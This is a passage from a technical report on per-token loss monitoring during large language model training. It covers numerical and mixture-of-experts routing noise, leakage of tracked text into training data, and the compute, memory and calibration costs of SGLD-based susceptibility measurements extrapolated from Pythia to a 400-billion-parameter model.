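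Evaluating inside the training job avoids loading the weights, because they are already on the GPUs. The full cluster needs only 1.7 seconds for 10 million tokens. But all 11,600 GPUs have to stop training, and if switching to evaluation and back takes 10 seconds, that pause uses 32 GPU-hours. In a separate job, 16 GPUs use about 0.6 GPU-hours waiting for the weights to load. An evaluation inside the run would therefore have to switch in under 0.2 seconds to use fewer GPU-hours. It is still useful for a small set of tokens that engineers want to see between checkpoints. For the main record, a separate job uses fewer GPU-hours and is also safer, because an error in it can't stop the training. Its setup can also stay the same when the training cluster changes. Two machines can keep up with one dense checkpoint every 48 minutes.

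### Numerical noise

The same weights and text can produce different losses. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding each to 1 in turn gives exactly 1. GPU programs, called kernels, split long sums into parts, and the split may change with the batch size, the number of GPUs or the software version.

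Evaluating one checkpoint twice under the same conditions will probably show no noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and tensor parallelism (the splitting of each layer across GPUs) stayed the same. The only exceptions were some kernels for integer weights, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal activations by 1 to 5 per cent. A useful noise test therefore has to vary whatever might change during the 90 days. If an update is unavoidable, the engineers should evaluate the latest checkpoint with both versions so that they can recognise the jump in the record.

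Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured the size of such effects in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2025). They varied the batch size and split each layer across one to eight GPUs. At each position, they took the largest difference in the top five probabilities across all setups, and these differences averaged 0.007 to 0.031, depending on the model and the test. A shift of 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and by about 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.1. These changes are far too small to be mistaken for a drop in loss from 6 to 1, but they could hide a slow drift or be mistaken for one.

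Noise in probabilities is a poor guide to noise in losses. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times alongside changing batch neighbours, on models of up to 12 billion parameters. About 90 per cent of the top-ten probabilities moved by less than 0.0001, and the noise was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. However, the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, were about equally noisy everywhere. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and rounding shifts the difference between their logits by a small amount $\delta$. Then, ignoring signs, the probability $p$ of the right token and its loss change by

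$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \ell \approx (1-p)\,\delta.$$

For $p$ = 0.01, the probability moves by only 0.01$\delta$ but the loss moves by 0.99$\delta$. Tokens the model has not yet learned therefore have the noisiest losses, even though their probabilities look stable. A noise test should report differences in loss, separately for tokens with high and low losses. Fu and colleagues found similar noise in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models, but every model they tested ran on a single GPU.

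Monitoring can avoid most of this noise more easily than a chatbot service can, because it evaluates the same tokens every time. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable results by padding batches to fixed shapes, so that ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. A tracked token set needs padding only in its last, incomplete batch. Keeping the batch size fixed matters more than choosing the one with the least noise. Published results disagree on which size that is, since noise grew with batch size in tests by Fu and colleagues but shrank in tests by Yuan and colleagues.

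If the number of GPUs has to change, special kernels can still keep the results identical. Those that Zhang and colleagues wrote eliminated the differences but made text generation take 22 to 63 per cent longer. That slowdown is expensive for a public service, but a similar one in monitoring would raise the cost of an evaluation from $11 to at most $18.

Higher precision also reduces the noise. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, Yuan and colleagues found large variation in BF16 and almost none in 32-bit arithmetic. They recommend storing 16-bit weights and converting each one to 32 bits just before use. They estimate that full 32-bit arithmetic doubles the time needed to generate text. The slowdown could be much larger for evaluating a tracked set, because generation spends much of its time moving weights through memory, while evaluating long texts is mostly multiplication.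 Repeating one evaluation in 32 bits on perhaps 100,000 of the tokens takes little compute and measures the rounding error.

### Routing noise

A rounding error can have a larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model, because when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference decides which one processes the token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through the same 30-billion-parameter model in two programs, one for training and one for generating text. About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. For small differences, their estimate of the divergence is half the mean squared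 difference in loss, so these values correspond to typical differences in loss of about 0.055 and 0.036.

The share of tokens whose probability more than doubled or halved was also about ten times as high as in the dense model. A search through 10 million trajectories for sudden changes will pick out these tokens. They may also be the interesting ones. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares alternative routes in the last expert layer of the same 30-billion-parameter model and finds that the choice of route matters a great deal for tokens the model is uncertain about, but hardly at all for those it predicts confidently.

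When Ma and colleagues forced the training program to use the experts that the other program had chosen, the divergence fell by half, almost to the level of a dense model. The same method can test whether routing explains a discrepancy between two evaluations of one checkpoint. It is unsuitable for comparing different checkpoints, because changes in routing are part of what the model has learned. Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert accepts per batch, so a token's route can depend on the other texts in the batch. One can detect this dependence by shuffling sequences between batches of the same shape and comparing the losses and expert choices.

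### Tracked text in the training data

A loss can also drop because the model has trained on the tracked passage itself. The measurement is then correct, but the drop reflects memory of one text rather than a new ability. *Copying Before Suppression* uses a text sample from the Pile, the corpus Pythia trained on, to check whether prediction was getting worse in general. The overlap probably does little harm there, but it could be seriously misleading if the sample were used to date when a model learns to copy names.

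The best way to keep tracked text from leaking into the training data is to set the tracked documents aside before training and search the rest of the data for long exact matches, such as 50 tokens. This search misses translations and reworded copies. If the project also records which documents the model sees at each step, engineers can check whether a suspicious drop in loss came just after the model trained on a matching text. They can also measure the effect of exposure directly by adding a few spare passages to the training data at known steps and tracking their losses.

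As another check, the engineers can copy the news report, replace Kowalczyk with an invented name of the same length in tokens, and track the loss on the name's second mention in both versions. If the loss drops in both at about the same time, the model has probably learned to copy names. A drop only in the original suggests that the model has memorised the report.

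## What one susceptibility measurement costs

Measuring per-token losses takes one evaluation per checkpoint, which costs $11 for ten million tokens in the dense reference run. Measuring susceptibilities takes hundreds of evaluations per component, because the losses must be measured at many weight settings around the checkpoint, and the sampler needs thousands of gradient steps to reach those settings. With the sampler settings of the largest published per-component run, measuring susceptibilities at each checkpoint would use 0.008 per cent of the training computation if the whole reference model were treated as one component, and 127 per cent if every attention head were measured. Both percentages are extrapolated from a model with 1.4 billion parameters to one with 400 billion.

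### How a chain moves

An SGLD chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats one small update. Let $v$ be the weights of the component and $v^*$ their values at the checkpoint. All other weights stay fixed. Elliott and Murfet write the update as

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl[n\beta\, g_t + \gamma\,(v_t - v^*)\Bigr] + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of training text, and $\eta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise for every weight. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling at a single point.

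The effect of the settings is easiest to see for a single weight. Suppose the loss rises as $\tfrac{h}{2}(v-v^*)^2$, so that its gradient is $h(v-v^*)$, and let $k = n\beta h + \gamma$. Each step then multiplies the distance from $v^*$ by $1-\epsilon k/2$ and adds noise with variance $\epsilon$. The variance $V$ of the weight stops changing when

$$V = \Bigl(1-\frac{\epsilon k}{2}\Bigr)^2 V + \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

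for small steps. The step size $\epsilon$ has dropped out. It determines how fast the chain moves (it takes about $2/\epsilon k$ steps to forget its starting point) but hardly affects how far it spreads. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $4/k$, the distance grows at every step and the chain diverges.

The inverse temperature $n\beta$ and the localization strength $\gamma$ determine how far the sampled weights spread around the checkpoint. A higher $n\beta$ keeps the chain closer to the checkpoint in directions where the loss rises steeply. In flat directions only $\gamma$ limits the spread, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.058 for $\gamma = 300$. That is about three times the size of a typical weight of, say, 0.02, which is consistent with a warning from Ji and colleagues that standard localization moves each weight by several times its magnitude. The next section discusses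 whether such draws still describe the checkpoint.

The other settings determine the amount of computation. The batch size is the amount of text used to compute each gradient. A small batch takes less computation, but it adds random error to the gradient that the formula for $V$ doesn't account for. Several chains start from the same checkpoint with different noise, so that the result doesn't depend on one unrepresentative trajectory. Consecutive steps give nearly the same weights, so the software takes many steps between draws.

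Gordon and colleagues list their settings for six Pythia models, and *Patterning in Practice* lists the settings for a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2.

| Setting | Pythia-14M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | 3 | 10 | 300 |
| Localization $\gamma$ | 300 | 300 | 50,000 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 16 |
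| Chains | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Draws per chain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps between draws | 55 | 160 | 30 |
| Total steps, all chains | 22,000 | 64,000 | 12,000 |

These runs used a preconditioned version of SGLD, which gives each weight its own step size. The sampler keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides $\epsilon$ by the square root of this average plus a small constant, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD for their 3-million-parameter model, with a much larger step size of 0.001.

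### From draws to a susceptibility

At every draw, the software runs the tracked token set through the model and records each token's loss. For draw $t$, let $\phi_t$ be the increase in the overall loss relative to the checkpoint, and $d_t = \ell_{xy}(w_t) - L(w_t)$ the token's excess loss. An ordinary covariance would be the average of the products $\phi_t d_t$ minus the product of the two averages. The estimator that Baker and colleagues use differs in one place:

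$$\hat\chi^C_{xy} = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\phi_t\, d_t \;+\; \bar\phi\;\bar d^{\,\text{full}}.$$

The $r$ draws and the average loss increase $\bar\phi$ come from chains that vary only the component's weights. The average excess loss $\bar d^{\,\text{full}}$ comes from separate chains that vary all the model's weights.

This can change the sign of the result. In the made-up example from the first section, the products average 0.0325, the mean loss increase is 0.025 and the mean excess loss is 1.25, which gives a susceptibility of −0.00125. If the excess loss averages 1.35 on the full-model chains, the susceptibility becomes −0.0325 + 0.025 × 1.35 = +0.00125, even though the component's own draws are the same.

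An error in a token's full-model average therefore affects that token's susceptibility for every component, so extra full-model chains are worth running to make these averages more precise. With 16,128 heads, doubling the full-model chains adds less than 0.01 per cent to the total compute. The shared averages may also contribute to the response that all heads have in common, since the second term has the same pattern over tokens for every component and differs only by the factor $\bar\phi$.

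The overall loss $L$ is an average over all training data, so in practice it is estimated too. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated it from small batches, and the susceptibilities, which should average to zero over the training examples, did not do so exactly. If the tracked tokens are a representative sample of the training data, the software can instead use their mean loss at each draw as $L$. The excess losses then sum to zero at every draw, so the susceptibilities also sum to zero.

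### Why each component needs its own chains

The need for separate chains follows from the definition of the component's loss change. Let $u$ be all the weights outside the component. The full definition in Baker and colleagues is

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\bigl[L(w)-L(w^*)\bigr].$$

The delta function is zero unless every weight outside the component equals its checkpoint value. Averages that involve $\phi_C$ therefore cover only the slice of weight space where only the component's weights vary. A chain that varies all the model's weights has no chance of landing on that slice. A chain for one head stays on that head's slice, and the slices of two heads meet only at the checkpoint.

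The methods appendix in Baker and colleagues' paper confirms that expectations containing $\phi_C$ use samples drawn with the weights outside component $C$ fixed, and that only the separate average of the excess loss uses the full model. With $H$ components, a measurement therefore needs $H$ sets of restricted chains and one set of full-model chains. Baker and colleagues identify the need for these separate samples as the main limitation on applying the method to larger models.

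Copying a head's weights from a full-model draw into the checkpoint would not give a valid restricted draw. In the full-model draw, the rest of the network also moved and may have compensated for changes in the head, so the head's weights follow a different distribution than if they had moved alone.

The delta function also affects how to read the results. Elliott and Murfet show that the exact susceptibility contains a factor for the probability of the component's slice, which the software never calculates. The factor is the same for all tokens, so the pattern over tokens is meaningful. But it differs between components and can change during training, so raw sizes are hard to compare between two heads or two checkpoints. Dividing each component's susceptibilities by their standard deviation over tokens removes the factor, but it also removes real changes in overall size, so a head whose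 responses to all tokens double looks unchanged.

Other observables do not need separate chains. The reward-model study used losses on parts of a benchmark, which are defined for every setting of the weights, so one set of full-model chains was enough for either 3 or 15 observables. We can therefore learn little from the work on a 9-billion-parameter model about how much compute it takes to measure components. The largest published example of measuring components is still Pythia-1.4B.

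### The cost relative to training

A sampling step consists of a forward and a backward pass, so by the counting rules it takes $6N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. A draw is an evaluation and takes $2N$ per token. Let $s$ be the number of steps over all chains, $b$ the tokens per batch, $n$ the number of draws over all chains and $q$ the tracked tokens. For $H$ components, the cost relative to training on $D$ tokens is

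$$\frac{H\,(6N s b + 2N n q)}{6ND} = \frac{H s b}{D} + \frac{H n q}{3D}.$$

The full-model chains add one more set, which matters only when $H$ is small.

The number of parameters doesn't directly affect the ratio of measurement compute to training compute, because a model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute for each sampling step and each training step. But larger models also have more components, which raises the ratio, and developers train them on more tokens, which lowers it.

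The formula counts a complete backward pass for each step, but a restricted chain needs weight gradients only for its own component and no gradients for the layers below it. Software that skips the unneeded gradients uses about half as many operations per step, averaged over the components, as a later section explains. The sampling term is therefore about twice the necessary work for restricted chains.

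The formula also shows whether sampling or evaluation takes more computation. If a chain takes $j$ steps between draws, the two are equal at $q = 3jb$ tracked tokens. With 160 steps and batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this is 7.9 million tokens, so reducing the tracked set from a million tokens to 100,000 would save only about a tenth of the total computation. In the Gemma run, evaluation took about 50 times as much computation as sampling. The run took 30 steps of 16 preference pairs between draws, which took as much computation as evaluating 1,440 pairs, and then evaluated all 74,508 pairs in the training data.

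Baker and colleagues give a similar rule for the time one measurement takes, $mC(T + kF)$, where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of draws, $T$ the time of a training step and $F$ the time of a forward pass on each of $k$ datasets. This counts only one training step per draw. Gordon and colleagues took 160 steps between draws, so applying the rule to their settings would leave out nearly all the sampling steps.

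### Checking the formula against published runs

The Pythia-1.4B run measured 410 components: 384 heads, 24 MLPs and, presumably, the input and output embeddings. The table above implies 64,000 steps and 400 draws for each component, and the study used 780,000 tokens. Gordon and colleagues refer to Baker and colleagues for further details of the method, and the contexts in that earlier work are 1,024 tokens long. If the Pythia run used the same length, a batch contains 16,384 tokens and each component takes 9.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, nine tenths of them for sampling. All 410 components then take 4.0 × 10²¹ operations.

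At 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU, this is 2,760 GPU-hours. Gordon and colleagues used ten machines with four H200 GPUs each for at most five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours. They did not log the actual use. To finish the estimated computation within that limit, the GPUs had to sustain at least 230 teraFLOP/s, or about 125 if the software skipped the unnecessary gradients. Both speeds are plausible. If the contexts had been 2,048 tokens long, as in Pythia's training, the GPUs would have needed to sustain about 440 teraFLOP/s with complete backward passes, which is unlikely for a small model and research software.

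Baker and colleagues also give prices, which are a better check on the formula than a ceiling because a ceiling can only show that an estimate is too high. Measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost them about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B and about $2,000 for Pythia-410M. At $2 per GPU-hour and with the settings of Gordon and colleagues, the formula gives $5,200 and $1,500. The close match for the larger model is partly luck, because the settings and prices behind the published figures may have been different. Still, it suggests that the formula is right to within about a factor of two at this scale.

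Counting operations badly underestimates the GPU time needed for very small models. For the 3-million-parameter transformer, Baker and colleagues ran 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours to measure four copies trained from different seeds. The arithmetic should take a few GPU-hours at most, but the run took 800. Small matrices leave most of a GPU idle, and the count excludes time spent loading data and recording losses. A pilot on a tiny model is therefore useful for testing software but will greatly overestimate the GPU time per operation at full scale.

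By the formula, measuring the 410 components of Pythia-1.4B once takes 1.6 times as much compute as training the model, which took 2.5 × 10²¹ operations on about 300 billion tokens. Baker and colleagues say that measuring a model at roughly logarithmically spaced checkpoints usually takes about as much compute as training it. That may be true for small models with few heads and short chains, but it is not true for the settings used for Pythia-1.4B.

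### Extrapolating to the reference run

These estimates apply the Pythia-1.4B settings to the dense reference run, with complete backward passes, sequences of 1,024 tokens and a million tracked tokens. For each component, the 64,000 steps process 1.05 billion tokens, or 0.0070 per cent of the 15 trillion training tokens. The 400 evaluations add 0.0009 per cent.

| Components measured | Sets of chains | Share of training computation | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
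|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model as one | 1 | 0.008% | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| All layers | 126 | 1.0% | 250,000 | $500,000 |
| All heads | 16,128 | 127% | 32 million | $64 million |

These figures are all for one checkpoint. Measuring all layers at 154 checkpoints would take about one and a half times as much computation as the training run.

The compute needed to measure one component, as a share of training compute, is about a fiftieth of the share for Pythia-1.4B, because the reference run trains on 50 times as many tokens. But its model has 42 times as many heads, so measuring all of them still takes more compute than training.

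A chain is also slow, because each step depends on the one before. On 16 GPUs, a step of the reference model takes about 6 seconds, and a single chain of 16,000 steps and 100 evaluations takes 31 hours. Different chains can run at the same time, so a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could measure all 126 layers in about ten days. Measuring all heads would take the same cluster more than three and a half years.

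The largest uncertainty is whether these settings would be enough. Every run in the table of settings used four chains and 100 draws, although the largest model has over 600 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models may not need more, or it may be that nobody has tried more. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M but 249 in Pythia-1.4B, and they say one possible cause is that larger models are harder to sample. If a model with 400 billion parameters needs ten times as many steps between draws, measuring all layers would take about 9 per cent of training compute instead of 1 per cent.

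The estimates also assume that the sampler uses its GPUs as efficiently as the training run does, which is optimistic. Each chain processes about 16,000 tokens per step, compared with 16 million in the training run, and the GPUs holding one copy of the model have much less computation to overlap with their communication.

For the mixture-of-experts variant, the percentages are the same, because the computation needed for both sampling and training depends on the active parameters. A whole-model measurement would take about 250 GPU-hours. If each expert counts as a component, 256 experts in each of 80 layers would make 20,480 components, and measuring all of them would take 160 per cent of the training computation. If each expert processes 8 tokens in every 256, it would see only about 512 of the 16,384 tokens in a batch. Its gradients would be noisier than those of a head, so experts might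 need larger batches.

### Memory and random noise

Baker and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus write that splitting the sampling work across GPUs is standard practice, and that nothing prevents sampling models with 10 billion parameters at a reasonable cost. Their reasoning is roughly that anyone who can train a model can also sample it.

The rule holds for memory. Each moving weight takes 6 bytes for its 16-bit and 32-bit copies, 4 for its gradient and 4 for the preconditioner's running average. Pulling the weight towards the checkpoint also requires storing its original value, the anchor, which takes another 2 bytes if the checkpoint was saved in 16 bits, for a total of 16. Training with Adam takes 18 bytes by the same count, because it stores a second running average but no anchor.

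A whole-model chain for the reference run moves all 400 billion weights, which takes 6.4 TB of memory. That would fill 80 GPUs with 80 GB each, before any space for intermediate results. A restricted chain needs much less because each fixed weight takes only 2 bytes, or 0.8 TB for the whole model. Moving one layer of 3.2 billion weights adds 44 GB, and moving the 4 million weights in a head's query and output matrices adds about 60 MB. Restricted chains can therefore run on little more hardware than an evaluation, if the software processes each batch in small portions.

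The preconditioner may not be worth its memory in a whole-model chain. In the Gemma run, the constant in the divisor was 0.1. The gradient for a single weight in a model with billions of parameters is probably far smaller than that. If so, once the running average has settled, the divisor would be close to 0.1 for every weight, and the preconditioner would do little more than multiply the step size by ten. A test on a smaller model could show whether plain SGLD with a larger step gives the same results. If it does, dropping the preconditioner would save 1.6 TB of memory.

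Training software lacks only one part of the sampler, the random noise. Generating it takes little compute. A Gaussian random number takes perhaps a few dozen operations, while the gradient for a whole-model step in the reference run takes about 98,000 per weight. Coordinating the noise across GPUs is harder. If two GPUs hold different weights but start their random number generators from the same seed, they add identical noise to both sets of weights, and the chain explores far fewer directions than it should. Copies of the same weights on different GPUs do need identical noise, or they drift apart.

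Software can meet both requirements by calculating each random number from the chain's number, the step and the weight's position in the complete model. The noise then doesn't depend on which GPU holds the weight, so a chain can continue on a different number of GPUs with the same noise. A simple test is to run a small model on one GPU and on eight and compare the noise weight by weight.

The rule of thumb has a limit even when the software works. A developer that can train a model can run one chain at a time, but a full measurement needs separate chains for every component. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1,024 heads, the formula gives about 50,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 per checkpoint, which a large developer might well consider reasonable. The $64 million for the heads of the reference model is harder to justify, even though the memory and software needed for each chain are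 still no obstacle.

### Small steps and 16-bit rounding

Rounding can turn the sampler into a different algorithm without warning. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so adding less than half of that to a stored weight has no effect. With the Pythia-1.4B settings and without the preconditioner, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, well above that threshold, but a gradient of 0.01 would change the weight by only 0.0000005 per step. If the software adds the gradient term and the noise to a BF16 weight in two separate operations, the gradient term is lost.

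BF16 rounding also removes the pull towards the checkpoint. Each step, the pull moves a weight by 0.15 per cent of its distance from its checkpoint value, but BF16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2 per cent of the weight. For a weight that started near zero and has drifted far away, the distance nearly equals the weight, so the pull is always too small to register. The weight then follows a random walk, whose standard deviation after 16,000 steps is 0.4, twenty times the size of a typical weight.

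In one test on Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues removed the loss gradient but kept the pull towards the checkpoint, and found 288 clusters instead of 510. A sampler that lost the gradient by accident would still produce susceptibilities, and some of them would look meaningful.

Adding all the terms in 32 bits and rounding only once is better. When the noise is much larger than the spacing between BF16 numbers, it randomly pushes the rounding up or down, which preserves the small gradient term on average. This fails for small step sizes and large weights. At a step size of 10⁻⁷, the noise in plain SGLD is 0.0003, but a weight near 1, as in many normalisation layers, must change by at least 0.002 to change its BF16 value. The safest choice is to keep the moving weights in 32 bits and round a copy for each forward and backward pass. For a layer of the reference model, the 32-bit weights take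 13 GB.

### Storing the losses

The 400 draws for one component produce 400 losses for each tracked token. At 4 bytes per loss, the complete record, or trace, for a million tokens takes 1.6 GB per component. For each checkpoint, traces take 200 GB for all 126 layers of the reference model and 26 TB for all its heads.

The software can avoid storing them by updating a running covariance. For each token, it adds the product $\phi_t d_t$ to a running sum at each draw. It also keeps the sum of the $\phi_t$, which is a single number per component, and the average excess losses from the full-model chains, which all components share. The final result is one susceptibility for each token and component, which takes 65 GB for all heads and a million tokens. The sums should use 64-bit numbers while the chain is running, because the final step subtracts two numbers that may be nearly equal, as 0.0325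 and 0.03125 are in the example above.

Storing a running covariance instead of the traces takes 400 times less space but saves little money. At the assumed price of $20 per terabyte, the traces for all heads cost about $520 a month to store, while producing them costs $64 million. With the traces, engineers can later discard draws from the beginning of a chain, compare the four chains or remove one that diverged. A running covariance allows none of this unless the software keeps separate sums. Keeping a separate covariance for each chain takes 260 GB for all heads and at least allows comparisons between chains.

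For a whole-model measurement, the trace can be smaller than the results calculated from it. The 1.6 GB trace is enough to calculate the Bayesian influence function for any two of the million tracked tokens, while storing its values for every pair would take about 2 TB.

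## Calibrating the sampler and checking its output

The cost estimates so far assume that the engineers already know good sampler settings. Nobody knows them for a model with 400 billion parameters, and finding them takes trial runs. The engineers also need a way to tell a good run from a bad one, which is difficult because a chain that has wrecked the model still produces a susceptibility for every token and component.

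### Why settings do not carry over

In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the draws raise the average loss by $h/2$ times their variance of $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$. For many independent directions, the total rise is about

$$\Delta L \approx \frac12\sum_i \frac{h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

If most directions are so flat that $\gamma$ dominates the denominator, the sum is close to the total curvature divided by $2\gamma$. For example, if the curvatures of one head's weights add up to 60 and $\gamma = 300$, the loss rises by 0.1 and the model still works. If the whole model has a thousand times as much curvature, the formula with the same $\gamma$ gives a rise of 100, although guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Both the quadratic approximation and the model break down long before the loss rises that far. A value of $\gamma$ that suits one head can therefore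 be far too small for the whole network, and a value that suits a small network can be too small for a large one.

Curvature also changes during training. Ji and colleagues found that a typical component's Fisher trace in Pythia-1B fell by a factor of about nine before rising again late in the run. Sampler settings that work at the final checkpoint may therefore fail at an early one.

The one theoretical rule sets $n\beta$ to $n/\log n$ when estimating a learning coefficient from $n$ data points. This gives 636 for the 5,475 tokens that Ji and colleagues scored, but would give about 5 × 10¹¹ for the 15 trillion training tokens of the reference run. At that value, the chain would diverge along a direction with a curvature of 1 at any step size above 10⁻¹¹. The susceptibility runs in the previous section used values from 3 to 300, so $n\beta$ has to be chosen by trial and judgement instead.

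The published settings give only weak guidance for larger models. Gordon and colleagues used the same step size and localization for all six Pythia models. The number of steps between draws was highest, at 200, for the 70-million-parameter model, so it did not simply grow with model size. But the run on the 9-billion-parameter reward model used a localization 167 times as strong and a hundredth of the step size. That model also differed in architecture and training objective, so it is unclear which difference required the change. The papers list only the settings of the final runs, so their compute figures may leave out much of the calibration.

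### The price of a search

If the engineers try 20 combinations of settings at each of three checkpoints (early, middle and late), they run 60 trials. The cost depends on how much of the model each trial measures.

| Search plan for the dense reference run | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 126 layers, full-length chains | 15 million | $30 million | 60% |
| Four layers and the whole model, full-length chains | 600,000 | $1.2 million | 2.4% |
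| The same five, with short trials and two finalists | 120,000 | $240,000 | 0.5% |

Each set of full-length chains takes about 2,000 GPU-hours. The cheapest plan first runs every trial with a tenth of the steps and draws, which takes 60,000 GPU-hours in total. It then runs full-length chains for the two best combinations of settings at all three checkpoints, which takes another 60,000. Measuring all layers at one checkpoint costs $500,000, and this search adds about 50% to that. If the same settings serve ten checkpoints, the search adds 5% to the total cost of measuring them.

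A short trial can make weak localization look safer than it is, because the trial stops while the weights are still close to the checkpoint. In a flat direction, it takes about $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps for the effect of a chain's starting point to fade. With a step size of $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, this is 670 steps for $\gamma = 300$, so 1,600 steps are just about enough. For $\gamma = 30$, it is 6,700 steps.

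Heads, layers and the whole model may also need different settings. Ji and colleagues reduced the step size from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a head to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole model. They calibrated on heads at one early checkpoint, step 2,000, and scaled the other settings by hand. This takes much less compute than 60 trials, but they later found that their chains had moved far from the checkpoint.

If no single combination of settings works for all three checkpoints, the settings have to change partway through the record. The engineers should then measure at least one checkpoint with both the old and the new settings, because otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from a change in the sampler.

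### Traces, chains and settings

The loss trace, the average loss at each step of a chain, is the first thing to check. In a healthy chain, it rises from the checkpoint's value and levels off. If it explodes, the step size is too large. If it falls below the checkpoint's value, the chain is continuing the training, which is a particular risk for a checkpoint from the middle of a training run.

If a trace is still rising when the chain stops, the result depends on the chain's length. In their sweep over all checkpoints of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues had complete traces for 20,654 measurements of single components. In 90.5 per cent of them, the loss was higher in the second half of the last 60 draws than in the first. This is expected for the heads, where $\gamma$ was 0.012, because the formula above gives 6.7 million steps for localization to take full effect at that strength, and the chains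 took only 160. Averaging over only the last 60 draws instead of all steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the order of the components, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two rankings. A chain that has not settled can therefore still rank components consistently, even though its estimates of their absolute sizes are unreliable.

The next check compares several chains. A common statistic, $\hat R$, is roughly the square root of the ratio of the variance over all chains to the average variance within one chain, so it is close to 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated ones. In a separate experiment with seven components, Ji and colleagues required an $\hat R$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. Only 405 of 630 comparisons passed, although each run had four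 chains with 1,024 draws and used exact gradients of the whole data set. Most failures came at high inverse temperatures, where the steepest directions require small steps, so the sampler moves slowly along the other directions. The published susceptibility runs have 400 draws in all, so they could hardly pass this test even if every draw were independent.

For susceptibilities, comparing the results themselves is more useful. The software can compute the susceptibilities once from chains 1 and 2 and again from chains 3 and 4, and correlate the two versions over tokens. It should first subtract each token's average over all components. Otherwise the response that all components share can produce a high correlation even if the differences between components are noise. If the two halves have a correlation of $r$, the expected reliability of all four chains together is $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation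 of 0.5 gives 0.67. The halves must also use different training batches and separate full-model chains. Chains that use the same batches in the same order, as in the Pythia-1B sweep, can agree partly because they share those batches.

Lastly, the results should be stable when the settings change a little. Ji and colleagues doubled and halved the radius and the inverse temperature in a measurement confined close to the checkpoint, and the ranking of 18 components hardly changed, with correlations of 0.975 or more. But the draws in that test were still close to plain Gaussian noise, and the results grew in proportion to the inverse temperature and the squared radius. We would therefore expect the ranking to be stable even if the loss had no influence on where the chain went.

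None of these checks shows whether the draws still resemble the checkpoint, because four chains that all break the model in the same way will still agree with each other.

### How far the chains move

Ji and colleagues tested this directly. They ran two chains for each of four heads, one MLP and the whole of Pythia-1B at each of four checkpoints (24 cases). The text was nested brackets, and the loss counted only the closing ones. They defined a region in which the predictions are essentially preserved. Within it, the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half the root mean square of its entries.

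| Settings | Median displacement, in typical weight magnitudes | Median KL divergence | Whole-model loss at the final checkpoint (1.38 before sampling) | Chains ending in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep, $\gamma$ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 10.56 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, $\gamma$ = 100, step size 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, $\gamma$ = 100, step size 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 | 0 of 48 |
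| Strong localization, $\gamma$ = 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 1.41 | 48 of 48 |

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence on their own, since a displacement of three typical magnitudes already exceeds the limit of one half. The divergence is stronger evidence that the predictions changed, because even in the mildest standard case it is almost 80 times the permitted 0.02. With the original settings, the whole model became about as bad as random guessing.

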